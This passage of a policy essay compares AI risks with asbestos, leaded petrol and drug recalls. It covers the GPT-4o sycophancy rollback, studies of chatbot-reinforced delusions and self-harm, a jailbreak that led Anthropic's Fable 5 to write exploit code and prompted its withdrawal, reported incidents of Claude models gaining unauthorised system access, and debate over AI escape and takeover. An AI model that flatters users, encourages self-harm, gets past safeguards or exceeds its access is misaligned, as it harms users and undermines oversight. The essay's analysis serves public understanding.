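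However, OpenAI had warned of possible misuse, and its tests partly confirmed the warning by showing that extremists could have adapted GPT-2 as feared. It also said that misuse would become more likely as models became more reliable. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that five covert influence operations had used its much better models, though without gaining much of an audience. The warning was therefore mostly wrong about GPT-2 and partly right about its successors. Whether it counts as a false alarm depends on whether it was about one model or the direction of the technology, and OpenAI's announcement could be read either way.

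The staged release was easier to justify than the publicity. Some researchers had to wait up to nine months for the full model, but that was a small loss compared with publishing harmful open weights that nobody could recall. OpenAI also had a way to end the precaution, whereas Bendectin's manufacturer had no such way to return its drug to the market. In August 2019, OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the current version changed its mind.

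The amount of harm the delay could have prevented is less certain. OpenAI admitted that determined people could build a similar model themselves, so withholding the files would have slowed them down without stopping them. If a delay prevents only a tenth of the possible harm, that harm has to be ten times as likely to justify the delay as it would if the delay prevented all of it.

OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, gave another reason. He told MIT Technology Review that developers of much more powerful AI would need past examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one. This would have been a benefit even if GPT-2 was harmless. But Mazur argues that false alarms damage regulators' credibility and make it harder to deal with the next risk. The same applies to a company that practises in public on a model that turns out to be harmless. OpenAI could have released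 GPT-2 in stages with a much quieter announcement.

Others have since copied the method with mixed results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI introduced its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. Stability AI first let people use the model on the company's computers and planned to publish the files later, but someone leaked them after twelve days.

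## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, an AI fault found within days

In April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them even when they were wrong or at risk. OpenAI withdrew the update five days later. It could do so because it kept the model on its own computers, whereas Stability AI could not get back the files of Stable Diffusion once they were public.

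OpenAI described what happened in two statements, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the much more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. OpenAI is frank about its mistakes in both, but outsiders don't have the data to check its account.

### How the update went wrong

In the last stage of training, OpenAI gives a model prompts, scores its answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe and appeals to users. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user, and a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

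A new signal can change a model's behaviour. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80%, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

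The new version generally did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the automated and A/B test results than to these concerns, and released the update.

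After seeing the result, OpenAI called its decision to release the update despite testers' unease "the wrong call". It did not say how often testers had been uneasy about updates that then caused no trouble, so it is hard to know how seriously it should have taken their concerns. But the existing version worked, and another week of testing would have inconvenienced users very little.

Other criticisms of the release don't depend on how it turned out. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, yet no pre-release test specifically measured it. The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding the fault, because a trial that measures approval will tend to favour flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that people may prefer a sycophantic model's answers even when they are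 no better.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI's two accounts give these dates:

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since release began |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Some testers say the model feels slightly off | Not known |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the release | 0 |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete | 1 |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI recognises the problem and changes the model's standing instructions late that night | 3 |
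| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the earlier version | 4 |
| Tuesday 29 April | The earlier version is back, and OpenAI publishes its first account | 5 |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second account | 8 |

Users had been complaining in the meantime. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. By 30 April the blogger Willison (2025) had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem.

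As with thalidomide, the length of the delay depends on which event is treated as the first warning. OpenAI took three days from the start of the release to make a partial correction and five to restore the old version. The delay was somewhat longer if the first warning was the testers' unease, and longer still, perhaps by months, if it was the company's earlier discussions of sycophancy.

By any of these counts the response was quick, mainly because the fault was visible in the output. Someone who described a foolish plan and received lavish praise could see what was wrong without laboratory tests. Users could also post their conversations online, and other people could put the same question to the same model, whereas the mothers Lenz interviewed had no easy way to find one another. OpenAI could then replace the model for everyone at once with a working version it still had, while a government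 that bans asbestos still has to deal with the asbestos already in buildings.

The same central control had let the fault spread just as quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI completed the release within two days. If the harm had taken a year to appear, a great many people would have been exposed before anyone knew.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B results looked good. It said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also promised to announce even minor updates and their known limitations. In its first account, it had said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This promise is the hardest to test before a release, because long-term satisfaction takes a long time to measure.

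### The comparison with forever chemicals

The 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* argues that some harms from AI will build up too slowly for anyone to notice them this way. Forever chemicals, or PFAS, are synthetic compounds used in raincoats, food packaging and many other products. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont found that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. DuPont later found evidence linking the chemicals to birth defects and prostate cancer, but suppressed it. Public research took decades to catch up, and by then PFAS were in drinking water and human blood. Center for Humane Technology's *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* makes the same comparison in an interview with Rob Bilott, a lawyer who has fought PFAS manufacturers for nearly thirty years.

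The essay's example of a slow AI harm is software that ranks job applicants. A candidate can see an outright rejection, but nobody notices if the software consistently ranks some people a little lower. If this cut a candidate's chance of an offer from 10% to 9% per application, the chance of having no offer after 20 applications would rise from about 12% to 15%. Among 100,000 such candidates, roughly 3,000 more would have no offer, and none of them could tell that the software was responsible.

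The essay draws on American regulation of chemicals and radiation for ways to find harms like this. In 1983 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences divided risk assessment into four steps: identifying the hazard, working out how harm varies with dose, measuring people's exposure, and combining the results into an estimate of the risk. The committee wanted agencies to keep this work separate from the decision about how much risk to accept. AI companies could measure exposure to chatbots from their own logs, but nobody yet knows how harm varies with dose. Each extra hour of use might add a little risk, as regulators have long assumed for radiation, or there might be no risk below some level of use.

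By the essay's own account, the comparison is imperfect. The number of chemicals to regulate is fairly limited and the physics of radiation doesn't change, while new AI models keep appearing and a small adjustment can make one much safer or more dangerous. Restricting a system that produces text also raises questions of free expression that restricting a chemical doesn't. Another difficulty is that DuPont had evidence from rats, while the essay describes how AI could do cumulative damage but includes no measurement of it.

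The history of PFAS is still a good reason to start measuring early. Air Quality News reports a 2026 study that found PFAS in 98% of 10,566 blood samples, so unexposed people are very hard to find for comparison. Many people still don't use chatbots, so researchers can record their health now and later compare it with the health of users. Records that began before anyone suspected CFCs helped Farman's team in the same way.

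### Counting users in distress

The largest figures on chatbots and mental health come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. On that figure, the first group was about 560,000 people and the other two about 1.2 million each, with some people in more than one group.

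Very small rates are important but hard to measure. In a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, a problem that affects 0.01% of them in a week affects 120,000 people. A detector that found 90% of these people but wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 108,000 real cases and about 1.2 million false ones. Counting the flags would then overestimate the number of people affected by a factor of about 11. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

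A weekly figure also leaves out how long the problem lasts. Over a year, the total would be 120,000 if the same people were affected every week, and more than six million if different people were affected each week.

These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would be psychotic or suicidal in any given week whatever software they used, and some of them would mention it to a chatbot. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how many of these users would have been in distress without ChatGPT.

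OpenAI also reported that an update to its newer model, GPT-5, had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. Outside clinicians who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. These results are good evidence that the model's answers improved, but they don't measure how users fared afterwards.

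### Experiments on loneliness and dependence

Random assignment is the best way to separate the effect of a chatbot from the reasons people turn to one. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot.

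The most alarming result was that heavier users were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. But participants chose how much extra time to spend using it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole study, but the researchers could not say whether ChatGPT was the reason, because every participant used it.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had a better comparison group, since it assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial's 183 participants showed no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships after 21 days, and that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

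A month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), found that a chatbot designed to seek a relationship with its users had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. However, people who discussed emotional matters with an AI for a month had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A single conversation had no such effect, as one would expect if the harm were cumulative. The month-long difference is so small that it needs confirming.

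The Replika trial could easily have missed an effect of that size. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.06 with the same probability would take about 4,400 people in each group, or fewer if researchers adjusted for how people felt at the start.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. A difference of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone became very slightly worse, or that 5% of people became worse by 1.2 standard deviations and the rest stayed the same. Rare emergencies may not appear in a trial at all. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, a group of 981 people would include, on average, fewer than one person with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. These experiments are fairly reassuring about large average effects over a few weeks, but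 they provide very little evidence about delusions or suicide.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined slower effects. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app with thousands of artificial characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with the chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The associations were small. The researchers measured both chatbot use and time with others at the second survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Nearly 63% of participants had also dropped out by then, and the heaviest users were especially likely to leave.

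### Delusions and long conversations

The evidence on delusions is more detailed but comes from far fewer people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, were harmed by their chatbot use. Some believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel or awakened a conscious machine. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, it discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in just over half of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about a tenth.

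These logs establish that chatbots reinforced some people's delusions, which a survey could not have shown. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because many of the participants came from a support group and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Without a comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, it is also unclear whether the delusions would have developed anyway.

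GPT-4o produced 81% of the conversations for which the model was known. It was extremely popular, so this doesn't prove it was more dangerous than other models. But the logs are still evidence that sycophancy was not confined to a few days in April. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots by giving them conversation histories from 18 people who had reported such spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways characteristic of the spirals. OpenAI's rollback removed a sudden increase in flattery, but a milder form of the problem remained in chatbots for more than a year.

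Psychiatrists are cautious about the cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, treats the chatbot as one of several factors in a patient's deterioration, but not the primary one. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's existing vulnerability combines with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. This is plausible and would explain why most users are not harmed in this way, but it is still a hypothesis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the reported cases cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

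### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which makes a company responsible for a defective product even if the company was not careless. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. Both points matter, but neither rules out that other replies from ChatGPT made his condition worse.

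Seven more lawsuits followed in November. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". So far only the plaintiffs claim this, but if documents confirm it, the company had a much earlier and clearer warning than the testers' unease in April 2025.

In January 2026 a judge ordered that 13 cases be coordinated in San Francisco, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported. In August the court was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits in October.

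*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (March 2026) predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case. It adds that strict product liability may not apply, because courts have usually treated software as a service. A trial could uncover internal documents and complete chat histories, as the Vioxx lawsuits uncovered unpublished clinical trials. But even a verdict against OpenAI would settle only whether ChatGPT contributed to a particular death, not how many other users were at risk.

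### Different harms, different delays

OpenAI responded much more slowly to these problems than to the April update. *The Parallel Consultation* cites a 2023 paper in which the researcher Østergaard suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. In May 2025 OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. That October, about two years after Østergaard's warning and six months after the rollback, it announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. The 2023 paper offered only a hypothesis, which would not have justified withdrawing ChatGPT but was enough to justify testing how a chatbot responds to a delusional user.

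AI's harms differ in how long they take to appear. Flattery appears in the first reply, while the conversations that Moore and colleagues studied often went on for months. Any effect on friendships might take years to become clear, and an applicant whom software has ranked too low may never find out. OpenAI's five-day response is good evidence that a company can quickly correct a fault its users can see, but it provides almost no evidence about how soon anyone would discover a harm that users cannot see.

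## The June 2026 withdrawal of two AI models and action before harm

OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o only after users complained. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release and before anyone had reported harm. People who say governments always act too late have long asked for early action like this, but it is much harder to judge than late action because there are no victims to count.

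### The voluntary framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a model called Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The White House then drafted an executive order that would let officials examine such models before release. It scheduled the signing for 21 May but cancelled about three hours beforehand, after David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, phoned the president. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks raised a fear in the industry that voluntary reviews could become compulsory licensing.

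Frazier and Rozenshtein worried more about having no procedure. On 26 May, they predicted that when a serious AI threat arrived, the White House would improvise a response under political pressure and overreach. This was 17 days before the government acted against Anthropic, so hindsight can't have influenced the prediction, although such a general prediction of overreach can come true fairly easily.

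President Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the order told three agencies to decide which models counted as frontier (the most capable) models, then design a framework through which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before "trusted partners" received it. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, so on paper it was the opposite of approval regulation.

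### The withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable had extra safeguards against hacking and was available to everyone. Only a small group of organisations received Mythos, to use in defending computer systems. A person close to the company said the government had helped to test Fable and had approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

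Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. According to a source at Anthropic, at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived in the early evening, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

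The department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use the models, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

Officials gave several reasons. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The article also reported that the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full hacking ability. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,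 to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic denied any refusal and said officials had given no details in their first call.

Anthropic describes the jailbreak very differently. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model found a few minor vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

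Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions a system's defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. But Moussouris received the report from Anthropic, and the signatories' firms may have wanted the model back.

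On 26 June Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did.

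### What remains secret

The government did not publish its order. Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it on 16 June, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, but Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The public therefore has Anthropic's tests and the officials' remarks to reporters, but no government test results that could show which side was right about the jailbreak.

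Future historians may not find much more. In July, the official in charge of export controls told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). An interagency review would have left dated documents stating what officials believed and why. Without them, historians will have to rely more on the later recollections of people who have been blamed or praised for the decision.

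The legal basis is also uncertain. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Lawyers disagree about whether a company exports anything when customers send questions to a model on its computers and receive answers.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August but have not published it. Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asks which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether companies that take part may still share their models with other governments. Without these answers, a developer can't easily tell whether it needs to take part. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials could keep the tests secret but publish a threshold of computing power or ability above which a model needs review. The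 government already publishes similar technical thresholds for computer hardware exports.

Conner calls the result a licensing system in practice, and argues this at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and strong critic of the administration. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration agreed to a wide release on 8 July. Sacks, an ally of the president, had raised the same prospect of licensing in May, so the description does not depend on one side's politics.

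### Why the outcome can't settle it

Nobody has publicly traced an attack to the jailbreak. The jailbreak may have been harmless, or the withdrawal may have stopped attackers from using it in time. The models' safe return doesn't show which, because Anthropic had blocked the technique by then.

People could at least compare the United States, which vaccinated against swine flu in 1976, with countries that had not vaccinated anyone. Anthropic withdrew Fable from every country at once, so no such comparison was possible.

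Researchers could test the central claim without waiting for a disaster by giving Amazon's prompts to the models that remained on sale in June and having independent experts compare the answers. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable did almost nothing to keep this ability from attackers, because they could have used another model that evening.

The jailbreak was a weak sign of worse ones to come, though officials could reasonably argue that, in principle, a jailbreak can serve as such a warning. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry has narrow gaps, so someone would probably have found one in Fable whether or not a more serious gap existed. The testing before release provided stronger evidence. Anthropic, government testers and outside firms spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking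 abilities.

Some parts of the decision can be judged without knowing how dangerous the model was. Asking a company to pause a new product for a few days while experts examine a warning is a small precaution and easy to defend. If Anthropic's account of the telephone call is correct, the demand for a withdrawal within 90 minutes, without a description of the fault, is much harder to defend because Anthropic could not repair a fault it had not been told about. A rule based on nationality was also a poor remedy for a gap in the safeguards, because an American criminal could have used the gap just as easily. Earlier in the year, the Trump administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the withdrawal was connected to this dispute, but a published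 procedure would have made his denial easier to believe.

### Recalling a drug and recalling a model

In 1937 the FDA needed nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect the remaining bottles of the poisonous elixir of sulfanilamide. Anthropic withdrew Fable worldwide in an evening and restored it less than three weeks later, whereas Bendectin took thirty years to return to the American market. Because a government can reverse a withdrawal like Fable's so easily, it needs less evidence to order one.

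Switching off a model does not undo what people have already done with it. An attacker who had used Fable to find a flaw in a bank's software would still have known about the flaw on 13 June, just as a drug recall doesn't heal patients the drug has already harmed. Because control is central, a mistaken recall also affects everyone at once, including people using the model to protect their systems.

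The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by how seriously the product could hurt someone, and the AI industry had no equivalent in June. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily other people could discover it. By Anthropic's own description, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two and probably high on the others, because asking a model to fix some code takes no special skill. Adding the scores would therefore be misleading, since a technique that gives people nothing they didn't already have is harmless even if anyone can use it.

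None of this applies to open-weight models. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, so any precaution has to come before publication. For example, a developer can leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data, but people who download the model can try to restore the missing skills with further training, much as researchers trained GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda.

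American policy is least strict for open models, which cannot be recalled. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the framework would leave those models out. An exemption makes sense for open models too weak to add much danger, but less sense as they improve. Congress or the White House might find it hard to regulate them later. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow way to do so.

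### Whether there will be a chance to learn

People can learn from a mistaken recall or release, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that some dangers would not allow this. He defined an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. People usually manage danger by seeing what goes wrong, limiting the damage and changing their methods, which can't work if they can't recover from the first serious mistake. Bostrom concluded that societies must foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them, without the evidence that a first accident would have provided.

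The logic is sound, but it applies only to the final disaster. Smaller failures might come first and teach people enough to prevent it. Bostrom's argument also doesn't give a way to identify which technologies carry such a risk, and applying it to every frightening claim would justify almost any precaution if the imagined loss were large enough. For AI, the argument assumes that a failure could become impossible to stop or repair. That assumption would be much weaker if there were evidence that people could reliably shut down even a very capable system after it had copied itself to other computers.

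Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt development of the most advanced AI, doubt that smaller failures will teach people enough. They explain why in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). NASA's engineers understood the Apollo 1 spacecraft well enough to work out the probable causes of the 1967 fire that killed its three astronauts, and to redesign it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to alchemists who saw their colleagues go mad but did not know that mercury was poisoning them. When a model misbehaves, its developers train it to do so less often, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

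Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the warnings to be unclear. An AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might only make rare, clumsy escape attempts in a laboratory, rather than destroy a tenth of the planet, and people would get used to hearing about them. A disaster that got everyone's attention would probably involve a much weaker system, so people could draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that they needed to build better AI for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous after the COVID-19 pandemic, even though scientists had not ruled out a laboratory leak.

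They therefore predict that developers will suppress faults without understanding them, that similar faults will return in stronger models, and that governments will mostly ignore or misread the signs. The events of June 2026 fit this only in part. The government acted on the warning, shutting down a leading model about a day after Amazon's call. But it was worried about people misusing the model, while Yudkowsky and Soares mainly fear a model acting on its own. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and said it planned to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, review them independently. It will be evidence against the comparison with alchemy if that review traces the cause and the repair still works in much more capable models, but the comparison will look better if the same behaviour keeps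 returning.

The argument's central claim is that a superintelligence would give no warning before it acted. No one can test that safely in advance, so years without a catastrophe would count only slightly against the argument. But much of the argument would fail if developers learned to diagnose failures as reliably as air crash investigators do.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with most of this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, which they expect to take decades. Organisations have to change how they work, and they will be slow to trust AI where mistakes are dangerous. People would then meet most problems on a small scale first and have time to correct them. They favour resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They would rather strengthen defences, monitor incidents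 and keep several independent protections than try to stop dangerous models from spreading. They think restrictions on that spread would be hard to enforce and would probably concentrate power in a few companies.

They expect AI to cause familiar kinds of harm for some time, and ordinary defences to keep working if people maintain them. The jailbreak of Fable fits this view if Anthropic is right that it exposed only routine defensive work. Evidence against the view would include companies or governments handing critical decisions to AI within a few years without effective checks, or a disaster that spread faster than anyone could respond.

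A model that did great damage before many people used it would also be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Anthropic says that Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only a small group of organisations had it in June. Someone who stole such a model could attack software that the whole world already uses, so the slow spread of AI would protect nobody. But giving defenders such a model first is also a way to strengthen defences, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

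## How the chemical, drug and AI cases compare, and which lessons carry over

The US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 about a day after the first warning, while the British government took a hundred years to decide to ban white asbestos. The cases also differ in who had the evidence and in what anyone could undo afterwards.

| Case | First use | First credible warning | Effective restriction | Latency | Who held the evidence | Withdrawal possible? | Repair possible? |
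|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Late 1800s | 1898 | 1998 (British decision to ban) | Decades | Factory inspectors, doctors, companies | Sales yes, but much remains in buildings | No |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1975 to 1986 (US phase-down) | Days in factories, years in children | Mostly the producers until the 1960s | Yes, but lead remains in soil | Blood levels fell, but lost learning did not return |
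| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 | 1978 (US spray cans), 1987 (treaty) | Decades | University and government scientists | Products yes, released gas no | Slowly, by about 2050 to 2060 |
| DES in pregnancy | 1940s | 1953 (no benefit), 1971 (cancer) | 1971 in the US | About 15 to 22 years | Hospital researchers, in print | Yes | No |
| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1960 (nerves), 1961 (birth defects) | 1961 | Under nine months | Doctors in several countries; the maker's knowledge is disputed | Yes | No |
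| Vioxx | 1999 | 2000 | 2004 | Disputed, up to 18 months | Merck, and partly the FDA | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Before release | 29 April 2025 | Seconds for flattery, unknown for lasting harm | OpenAI, then any user | Yes, within days | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 11 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | No harm reported | Amazon, Anthropic, US government | Yes, within hours | No known harm to repair |

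The delays tend to get shorter down the table, but this may not mean that people have learned to respond faster, because slow harms take years to enter a list like this one. A historian writing in the summer of 1925 would have recorded leaded petrol as a quick response, because the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales seven months after the deaths at Bayway. The historian would have missed the harm to children's learning, which nobody had measured. The two AI cases are at that early stage now. One was a fault that users could see immediately, and the other was a weakness that researchers reported two days after launch. If chatbots are slowly damaging some people's friendships or judgement, nobody yet has the dates needed to add that harm to the table.

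Six of the eight products did serious harm, so the list has the same bias as the European Environment Agency's case studies. A row for Bendectin, a harmless drug that took thirty years to return to the market, would look very different.

Companies' control of the evidence explains less of the delay than the history of leaded petrol suggests. The DES trial was published 18 years before the FDA told doctors to stop giving the drug to pregnant women. The European Environment Agency accepts that not all of its cases show companies delaying or distorting the evidence. Somebody also needs a reason to act on what is known. By 1918, decades before regulators did much about asbestos, some American and Canadian insurers were wary of covering its risks. Insurers later dropped this caution even though the medical evidence was growing, and the mistake cost them billions of dollars. Compulsory insurance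 might give somebody outside the AI companies a similar reason to look for dangers, but insurers estimate risks from past claims, and there are no past claims for the worst AI risks.

Withdrawing a product is also much easier than repairing the harm it caused, and it is easiest when the product is an AI model running on its developer's own computers. Anthropic's launch page for Fable 5, for example, has one notice suspending access and another restoring it. Open weights may be harder to withdraw than asbestos, which surveyors can find in a building, because nobody can find every copy of a file. A critic who compares "AI" with one historical product therefore has to say whether they mean a model hosted by its developer or one released with open weights.

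### Lag measured in product generations

Tetraethyl lead did not change between 1923 and 1986, so a study's findings still applied to the fuel drivers were buying when the study ended. An AI company may replace a model before anyone has finished studying it, so the number of versions released between a warning and the response can matter more than the number of years.

Suppose a product does the same amount of harm in each year of its life, L, and that a study lasting T years begins at its launch. If a government ends sales as soon as the study is complete, the share of the harm it can still prevent is:

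share preventable = (L − T) ÷ L

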